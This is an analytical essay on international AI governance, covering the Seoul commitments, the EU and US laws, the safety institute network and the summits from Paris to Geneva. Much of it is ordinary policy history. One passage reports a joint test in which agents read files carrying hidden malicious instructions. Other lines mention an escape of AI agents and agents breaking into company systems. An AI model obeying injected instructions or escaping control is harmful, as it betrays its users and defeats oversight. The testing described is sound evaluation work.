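In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had not published details of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests until weeks after releasing the model. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians had a good case that the delay violated the spirit of the agreement, since safety information is most useful before people start using a model. But Google had a defence based on the wording, because the companies had promised to report on their models' capabilities and limitations without setting a date.

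A more serious change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped, in version 3.0 of its policy, its commitment to pause developing a model if safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but a company that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage. On this reasoning, if Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, less cautious companies might take the lead and the world would be no safer.

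The Seoul commitments could have solved this problem by having the main competitors make the same promise at the same time, but only if each company believed that the others would keep it. Eight signatories had not published a framework, several leading Chinese developers had never signed, and nobody had the power to penalise a company that went ahead. Anthropic therefore had some grounds to doubt that its competitors would match a pause. But it had been the first company to adopt such a policy, so its retreat gave the others less reason to keep theirs.

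METR's policy director, whose organisation had helped design the original, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no clear threshold ever forces a company to stop. Whether Anthropic broke the commitment it made at Seoul depends on how the sentence about evolving approaches is read. The company explained its change publicly, as that sentence requires, but the promise to hold back a model seems to have meant little if an explanation is enough to cancel it.

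Anthropic has kept revising the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists two further versions in April 2026 and another in May, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by November. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence, but outsiders must work out which version applied when the company released a particular model.

### From company promises to law

By then, parts of the Seoul commitments had become legal duties. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act either way. Developers of the most advanced models can show compliance by following the code, and those that refuse must show it another way. Meta refused to sign, while Mistral signed and so took on a duty to write a framework for its most advanced models, although METR had found no published framework from the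 company.

The code requires a "safety and security framework" before a developer puts such a model on the European market. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats these documents as the companies' existing frameworks under a new name. But the code is more detailed. Developers must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must define tiers of risk by what a model can measurably do, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. The code also keeps the most demanding part of the Seoul text by allowing developers to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

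California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and makes it an offence not to. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses nearly identical language but sets higher penalties. President Trump issued an executive order that month challenging state AI laws, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

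| | Seoul commitments | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Publish it | Submit it to the EU's AI Office | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company, covering four named dangers | Set by the company | Set by the company |
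| Fastest deadline for reporting incidents | None | Two days, for serious damage to critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million | $3 million for repeat offences |

A million dollars is a small sum for companies that spend billions on a single data centre. The American laws also do not generally ban releasing a model whose risks exceed the developer's threshold. A company in California must follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule is close to the Seoul sentence about evolving approaches, and it allows a company to do lawfully what Anthropic did in February 2026, a month after the California law took effect.

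It is hard to measure how much of this the lawmakers took from Seoul. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the companies' frameworks informed the rules in all three places, and the two are closely alike, since both include evaluations, capability thresholds, planned safeguards and a written document that ties them together. But three companies had such frameworks before the summit, and European and American officials could have copied those directly. Seoul's clearest contribution was to raise the number of published frameworks from three to 12 and to give the practice the backing of two governments. Lawmakers could then present their rules as requiring what most of the companies had already promised to do.

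This is the best example so far of soft law becoming binding in the way supporters of the OECD AI Principles had hoped, and it took less than two years. It was easier because the rules applied to only a few companies, which had written much of the content themselves.

### The thresholds that governments did not define

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to offer proposals on thresholds before the French summit in February 2025. They do not appear to have published any joint proposals by then or since. The companies still decide what counts as an intolerable risk, in Europe as well as in the United States.

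Governments do use numerical thresholds, but to choose which models to examine rather than to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that American and European rules single out models by the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's 2023 order set the line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>. Regulating by what a model can do would be more direct, but developers often learn this only after training it. The amount of computation is a rough substitute that a company can estimate in advance.

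California's lawmakers came a little closer to an answer by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The definition sets how severe the harm must be, but each developer still decides how likely that harm can become before it must act, and which test results would show this. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore reach opposite decisions, and both can say they followed their frameworks.

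### The network of institutes

Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but the United States gave the last place to Kenya before the network began. The ten members, which again did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

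In September 2024 Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, set out how the network of safety institutes might grow into an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The institutes would first evaluate frontier models and build up the network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the AI summits, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries that complied would be allowed to import the most advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to join. Belfield thought this might take years or decades, but that governments had already taken the first steps.

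The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, describes plans for shared research, testing methods and ways of interpreting results. Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The US government's share was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year.

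The members have carried out three joint tests:

- **November 2024:** the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, covering academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- **February 2025:** Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
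- **July 2025:** Singapore and the United Kingdom led a test of AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. It covered fraud, leaks of private information and cyberattacks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested agents. For fraud and leaks, they drew up 158 tasks and ran them in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but either hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read or were easy to carry out carelessly, for example by posting a message that contained a password. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or obeyed a hidden instruction. Two other AI models marked the results, and people checked their marking.

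The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at stake. Seah and colleagues kept the models anonymous and said they were more concerned with learning how to test agents than with the test results. This groundwork is useful because governments cannot rely on each other's tests until they know that the same model would get roughly the same score in London and Singapore. But the public could not learn from the exercise which products were unsafe.

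The United States helped lead the first test but is not listed as a participant in the other two. It changed its policy on AI safety after President Trump took office in January 2025. Britain was the first to rename its institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had always put most of its effort into severe risks, so its testing continued much as before.

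The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. CAISI was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The statement does not mention loss of human control, which the United States had recognised as a severe risk in Seoul. CAISI also received two tasks that fit poorly with international cooperation: assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

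The United States nevertheless stayed in the network. It attended a meeting in July 2025 and hosted another in San Diego that December, where the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain took over as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", and the work became more narrowly technical. This probably helped keep the Americans involved, since an administration hostile to global AI rules could still support better measurement. Even so, NIST (2026) said CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

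The network still had all ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for independent testers on choosing the right benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can do. The members planned to work on AI agents next. Of the steps Belfield had imagined, the members had made progress on shared evaluations, but no government had asked them to monitor compliance or carry out inspections.

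American testing became more important and less open. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not released the text in September.

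By November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The version on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing is a particular problem for a network built on comparing methods, because the other nine members cannot check or reuse work they never see.

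## Paris: why the summits turned from safety to adoption, and what came after

The companies that made safety commitments in Seoul had until the French summit to publish their frameworks, and ministers had hoped to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risks. But the summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris from 10 February 2025, had an official programme mostly about the benefits of AI and how to spread them. The final statement did not mention catastrophic harm, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

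### How Paris differed from Bletchley

France called its event the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Macron wanted to replace talk of managing risks with optimism. Velasco's commentary *The AI Summit Series*, written before the event, lists five workstreams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the workstream on trust. The summit covered all kinds of AI and drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 at Bletchley.

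The change is clearest in the final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Frontier AI | Access to AI, work, sustainability, innovation and international cooperation |
| Worst outcome mentioned | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
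| Loss of human control | A substantial risk | Not mentioned |
| Developers of the most advanced models | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | No special responsibility; the text notes the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| Specific concerns | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Unequal access, market concentration, energy use, information integrity |
| Next steps | Research on the risks, national policies to deal with them, further safety summits | A public-interest AI platform, studies of AI's effects on jobs and energy, support for the UN's planned panel and dialogue |

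The governments at Bletchley had already written about human rights, bias and help for developing countries. The Paris statement dropped their passage on frontier AI. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they praised the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety. But the only work on risks they promised to continue was on information integrity and transparency.

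The largest announcements were about investment in AI. Macron said France had secured €109 billion for the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a European total of €200 billion, made up of €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion that the Commission promised to add.

Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to support shared data, open tools and technical help for poorer countries. France and two UN agencies also started a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and only ten countries.

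The safety work begun at Bletchley continued at the edges of the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio's team had published the first full International AI Safety Report less than two weeks earlier. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the summit's organisers put the discussion of the report in a back room. Other organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the summit itself, and they used the stage to show new products. The deadline set in Seoul therefore passed with little official attention to which companies had met it.

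China was an exception to the general lack of interest. It used the week to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American institutes, and Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing risks.

### Who signed and who refused

News reports and commentaries gave totals from 57 to 61 signatories. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. A French list from the last day of the summit also has 58 numbered countries, but includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, perhaps because a few signed late.

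China and India signed, but six governments that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley participants besides Britain and the United States had refused, but a government could also be missing because it had not yet decided.

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he said, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). He criticised the EU's data protection and online content laws. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing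 pressure on its technology companies (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*). He left before von der Leyen gave the next speech.

Vance also made a more substantial argument about competition. He pointed out that large AI companies often ask for safety rules, which can protect them from smaller rivals that struggle to comply. Amba Kak, who criticizes the same companies from a very different political position, had raised a similar fear at Bletchley. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took the argument seriously but doubted that the administration would act on it, because the administration seemed to be retreating from strict enforcement of competition law. They also noted that Vance and the Paris signatories both broadly wanted AI to improve jobs instead of eliminating them.

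The United States reportedly did not sign because of the statement's references to inclusivity and diversity, the environment and multilateral cooperation. According to RUSI, The Times reported on the summit's first day that Washington had demanded a text that left out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final statement mentions the environment and the UN repeatedly, but not existential risk. If The Times was right, France rejected two of the demands and accepted the third, which was a small concession because a leaked draft had already barely touched on the concerns raised at Bletchley.

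Britain gave a different explanation. A government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

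The complaint about security was accurate, because the statement covers only civil uses of AI and does not discuss weapons or cyberattacks. It was also consistent with Britain renaming its AI institute within days. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, struggled to identify anything in the text that the government opposed. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the refusal came partly from a wish to stay close to the United States. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

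### Why the agenda changed

Most of the change from safety to adoption was in place before Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. The Future of Life Institute was already using the name AI Action Summit in September 2024. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their working group on governance, which included 29 countries, met for seven months before the event, so it must have begun by about July 2024. Safety researchers seem to have underestimated the significance of the change. In September 2024, Belfield still expected regular AI summits to coordinate the regulation of frontier AI, with Bengio's reports as their scientific basis.

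**French industrial aims** best explain the new agenda. The organisers hoped the summit would bring investment to Europe's AI sector and make the region a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). France had Mistral, one of the few European companies building large models, and nuclear power stations that could supply data centres. Macron told investors, "Plug, baby, plug". France already had these aims in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, when it joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

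France could act on those aims because each summit's host controlled the agenda. No rule required France to keep Britain's title, topics or guest list, and no other government could veto the changes. Sunak had used the same freedom to make frontier AI the subject at Bletchley.

Some governments and experts had also tired of warnings about extreme risks. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul had already given innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. The opening speaker in Paris told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" as well, although fatigue with warnings about extreme risks should have left more time for it. CSIS similarly noted that Macron, in describing the European approach, spoke of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, but not of the fundamental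 rights and trustworthiness that the European Commission had emphasised since 2020.

The change of American government came too late to explain the workstreams, but it largely explains why the summit ended without agreement among the main AI powers. Its influence on the statement is less certain. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had agreed to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. His speech cannot have caused the omission of catastrophic risk, though American officials may have pressed for that omission privately. Tasioulas and colleagues also saw a wider "Trump factor", in which the threat of tariffs and American withdrawal pushed Europe towards lighter regulation, and cited the EU's decision to abandon a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

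DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, three weeks before the summit. The Chinese company's success suggested that developers outside the leading American companies could still catch up, which made European ambitions look more realistic. Von der Leyen told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". But she had reasons to say this without DeepSeek, and the release at most strengthened the French organisers' existing enthusiasm for competition.

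### Whether the change was an improvement

Tasioulas and colleagues called the Paris statement a "welcome shift" from the focus on existential threats at Bletchley. They thought it came closer to widely shared concerns, such as human rights, inclusion, sustainability and the future of work. But they criticized the leading democracies for failing to agree on a common approach to regulation, and called the summit a missed opportunity.

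Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the summit had not continued the work begun in 2023 and that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". He admitted that he and others in AI safety had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity, and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign such a vague statement.

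The two sides disagree about what the summits were for. If they are the main place where governments discuss AI, it is reasonable for them to spend most of their time on matters that already affect millions of people. But the OECD, UNESCO and the UN were working on those matters before Bletchley, and the summits were the only large forum that concentrated on the most capable models. When the French hosts gave up that subject, they added to work already under way elsewhere and left no large forum concentrating on those models.

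The statement also did less for common concerns than its list of topics suggests. On jobs, the signatories agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effect on employment, but they gave workers no new protection against losing their jobs to AI. On energy, they held a discussion and welcomed a new observatory at the International Energy Agency. Some European officials, disappointed by the lack of results, told CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN and GPAI.

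### How a series without rules can drift

The AI summits began without a treaty or a permanent secretariat, both of which the annual UN climate conferences have. Each host can change the subject before passing the series to a government with different interests. Nobody has a standing duty to check what happened to earlier promises, so no office was responsible for following up when the ministers' thresholds did not appear in Paris.

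A week before the summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that political attention could fade and the series' focus could drift. Its 30 authors included Bengio, Belfield and Nicolas Miailhe, who had argued for an AI panel in 2018. They considered the first two summits successful, but thought the results had depended on hosts who knew a lot about AI safety and could organise a complicated event quickly, and that later hosts might lack that knowledge or ability.

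The memo proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. It would admit countries that met published criteria, such as having leading AI companies or a concentration of experts. The memo suggested 15 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, with the main companies as observers if only governments could be members. The second track would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public. The host could choose the second track's topics, but members of the first would set their own agenda, and any political declaration would concentrate on advanced AI.

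Three successive hosts would plan together, an idea borrowed from the EU, where successive holders of the Council presidency agree on an 18-month programme. Under this system, Britain or South Korea could have reminded France of unfinished work, and France would have helped India prepare. Members of the first track would choose each host two years in advance from the countries that bid, and the role would rotate between regions.

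Velasco and colleagues preferred a small permanent team that would keep the records from one summit to the next, while each host added its own staff. They thought a full secretariat would be expensive and could limit a host's freedom. It might also lack trust if it were run by an existing organisation such as the OECD, which does not include China. GPAI's experience supports their caution, since it had a secretariat from the start and still suffered from uncertain funding and disputes about its purpose.

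These proposals would work best against forgetfulness, but it is much less clear that they would have changed the outcome in Paris, where the host had other priorities and the United States, the most powerful participant, had just changed its policy. Under the proposals, hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produced, and the United States would have sat in the first track, where Vance's objections would have counted for more. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that lasting political support matters more than any particular design, and that hosts put so much effort into these events partly because they can shape them.

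Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a different lesson and advised against bringing Bletchley's goals back into the next summit, because combining extreme risks with social questions and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them. He wanted safety and security to have separate channels, starting with the British and American institutes and their allies. A narrow focus on the most advanced models would require few rules for the wider economy, so the Trump administration might accept it. Countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides find common ground. He also thought a serious international incident might change governments' minds.

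### New Delhi

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South and far larger than the others. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that India opened it to 300,000 people, and describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Indian government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, well above the French figure.

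The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than most people expected, according to Fortune (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government-backed site, gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed it.

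Governments with so little in common could agree because the text requires almost nothing of them. It has seven themes, including skills, access to computing resources, science and energy efficiency. On most of them, the signatories only "take note" of a new platform, charter or set of principles, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Brookings sees this as why the United States could sign in New Delhi after refusing in Paris, even though the head of its delegation rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit. The New Delhi text also lacks most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not mention the UN, diversity or AI's effect on the climate.

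The British signature is harder to reconcile with the reasons ministers gave for refusing to sign in Paris a year earlier. They said the Paris text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text does not address how governments should govern AI together, and its short section on security recommends voluntary, industry-led measures. Britain may have signed to avoid offending India or being left out again. Either way, signing makes its explanation in Paris less convincing.

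The declaration moved further away from safety, and mentions neither the word nor frontier AI. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, contrasts this with the forecasts of company leaders who attended. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and again called for an international agency like the one for atomic energy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive within five years. Yet the new commitments AI developers made in New Delhi were much milder than those from Seoul, and dealt with sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

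The declaration also leaves out human rights, which the Paris signatories had mentioned more than once. Tasioulas and colleagues had hoped that the change in Paris, with less talk of extinction, would leave room for rights, inclusion and work. A year later, access to AI and training for workers were prominent in the text, but rights had disappeared along with catastrophic risk. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) found no concrete means of dealing with bias, surveillance or lost jobs, and noted that civil society and workers' organisations had little representation. It also criticised the failure to mention the UN's new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories had explicitly supported.

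DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, was more positive about who took part. African, Asian and Latin American governments had a central role for the first time. Their interest in using AI for farming, health and schools is a legitimate reason to hold a summit, but it does not require leaving out safety. A dangerous model can also harm people in countries that had no part in making it.

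Discussion of safety continued outside the declaration. As in Paris, specialists kept working on it while leaders talked about other subjects. Bengio presented the second edition of his report in New Delhi, and several organisations held sessions on testing and transparency. Brookings concluded that safety remained a practical problem for people who design tests and standards.

### Geneva in 2027

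The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the Geneva summit in June 2027. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone and, in the words of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The return of the word "safe" is a small change from New Delhi, but the wording could describe almost any AI policy and does not single out the most advanced models.

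The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the 2027 Geneva summit and has barred sponsors from influencing the agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It chose Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to direct the work. She knows how rival countries can share an expensive scientific project, which could help if the summit takes up joint research on safety. Switzerland also wants to involve developing countries and to connect the people who write rules more closely with scientists and AI users, according to La Télé.

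Some of what Velasco and colleagues recommended has happened informally. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes close collaboration with India during the preparations, and governments already know the next two hosts. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has offered to track what participants promised at each summit. But when Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) updated *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that July, they found that the series still relied on agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat. They again called for two tracks and a more durable team.

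Cooperation between hosts does not in itself protect safety. India helped lead the Paris summit and then moved further from safety toward adoption. Swiss politicians are aware that Geneva could be another summit with few results. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026), a column by a member of the Swiss parliament, argued in November that Geneva must produce more than a nice group photo.

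### Human control returns, outside the summits

By autumn 2026 the leaders of the United States and China were discussing the dangers of AI directly. After a meeting in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without explaining what they were, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control.

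The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The agreement Bessent described would cover much more, but neither government has put it in writing, so it is unclear what would violate it.

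These talks fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice better than the plan for a two-track summit does. They are narrow, they concern security, and they followed a serious incident, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, although there is no direct evidence that the escape led to the talks. But they leave out every other country and depend on two leaders whose relations could sour over trade or Taiwan.

Britain wants to bring more governments into such an agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. This agenda is closer to the concerns of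 Bletchley than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts, but Britain is pursuing it through the G20, an older forum, rather than the summit series it founded.

The G20 has some advantages. Its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, and Trump and Xi have already spoken in favour of human control, at least in general terms. But any agreement there would be voluntary, and the Trump administration opposes global rules on AI. Countries will find it easier to agree on the principle of human control than on disclosure and independent checks, which would let outsiders see whether a government or company was keeping its word. When the G20 adopted the OECD's principles in 2019, it dropped the instructions to report on progress.

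## Whether the early principles and bodies helped to bring about the summits

The OECD AI Principles and GPAI existed for years before the Bletchley summit, but that does not show that they helped to bring it about. Anyone who thinks they did has to defend three premises:

1. The early work produced a shared language, international bodies and contacts between people who dealt with AI policy.
2. The organisers of the summits used that language and those bodies and contacts.
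3. Without the early work, the summits would have come later or achieved less.

There is good evidence that by the end of 2020 the early work had led more than 40 governments to adopt the OECD's wording, given GPAI a secretariat and four working groups, and brought officials into contact with company researchers through both bodies. It is harder to show that the summit organisers used any of this, and harder still to show that it changed what they achieved.

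### What the summit texts share with the OECD principles

Diplomats like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted so that they don't have to negotiate it again. If they did this at the summits, the documents agreed there should contain phrases from the OECD's 2019 text. The Seoul column below draws on both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement.

| Subject | OECD, 2019 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
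|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "human-centric" | "human-centric" | "human-centric" | "human-centric" |
| Trust | "trustworthy" | "trustworthy" | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Growth | "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" | "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation" | "human well-being" | "sustainable growth" |
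| Openness | "transparency and explainability" | "transparency and explainability" | "transparency, interpretability and explainability" | "AI transparency" |
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "appropriate human oversight" | "meaningful human oversight" | none |
| Most capable models | none | "frontier" | "frontier" | none |
| Worst harm | "unreasonable safety risk" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
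| Limits on risk | none | none | "thresholds" | none |

Much of the general vocabulary of the early principles carried over. The closest match is the phrase about growth in the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, which follows the heading of the first OECD principle. The signatories used this phrase to describe earlier work, in a sentence welcoming "the international community's efforts so far". Their list of familiar concerns, such as fairness, accountability and privacy, comes in a similar sentence. They needed mostly new terms for frontier AI.

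One passage on safety links the OECD principles to the Bletchley summit. In 2019 the OECD asked everyone who builds or runs an AI system to manage its risks at each stage of its lifecycle, according to their role. At Bletchley, governments repeated that safety matters across the lifecycle and said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a heavier responsibility. They may have started from the OECD's general duty and strengthened it for a few companies.

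Delegates knew the OECD text. The UK government's summary records that several countries welcomed the OECD's forthcoming review of it. The summit later influenced the text, since the OECD cited Bletchley when it added a passage on overriding AI systems in 2024.

Shared wording is still weak evidence of its source. Canada and France were already promoting "human-centric artificial intelligence" in June 2018, almost a year before the OECD adopted its principles, according to the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that had found 200 sets of AI ethics principles by 2023, and notes that "trustworthy" is among the words that recur in such documents.

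Some phrases in the later summit texts have closer sources than the early principles. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the titles of President Biden's 2023 executive order and of the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which the leaders in Seoul welcomed by name. The Paris signatories wrote of making AI sustainable "for people and the planet", a phrase that also appears in the OECD principles. But in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they credit the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a 2023 initiative on development finance.

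### Where the idea of an expert panel came from

Sunak proposed an expert panel on AI five years after Canada and France had proposed theirs. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that governments should "take inspiration from" the IPCC. At the end of the summit, he again named the IPCC as the model. He did not mention the Canadian and French plan in either passage.

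He could still have borrowed from it without saying so. One way to check is to look for features of the 2018 plan that the IPCC lacks. The International Panel on AI would have reported on request, guided policy, involved companies and campaign groups in its work, and covered almost every aspect of AI.

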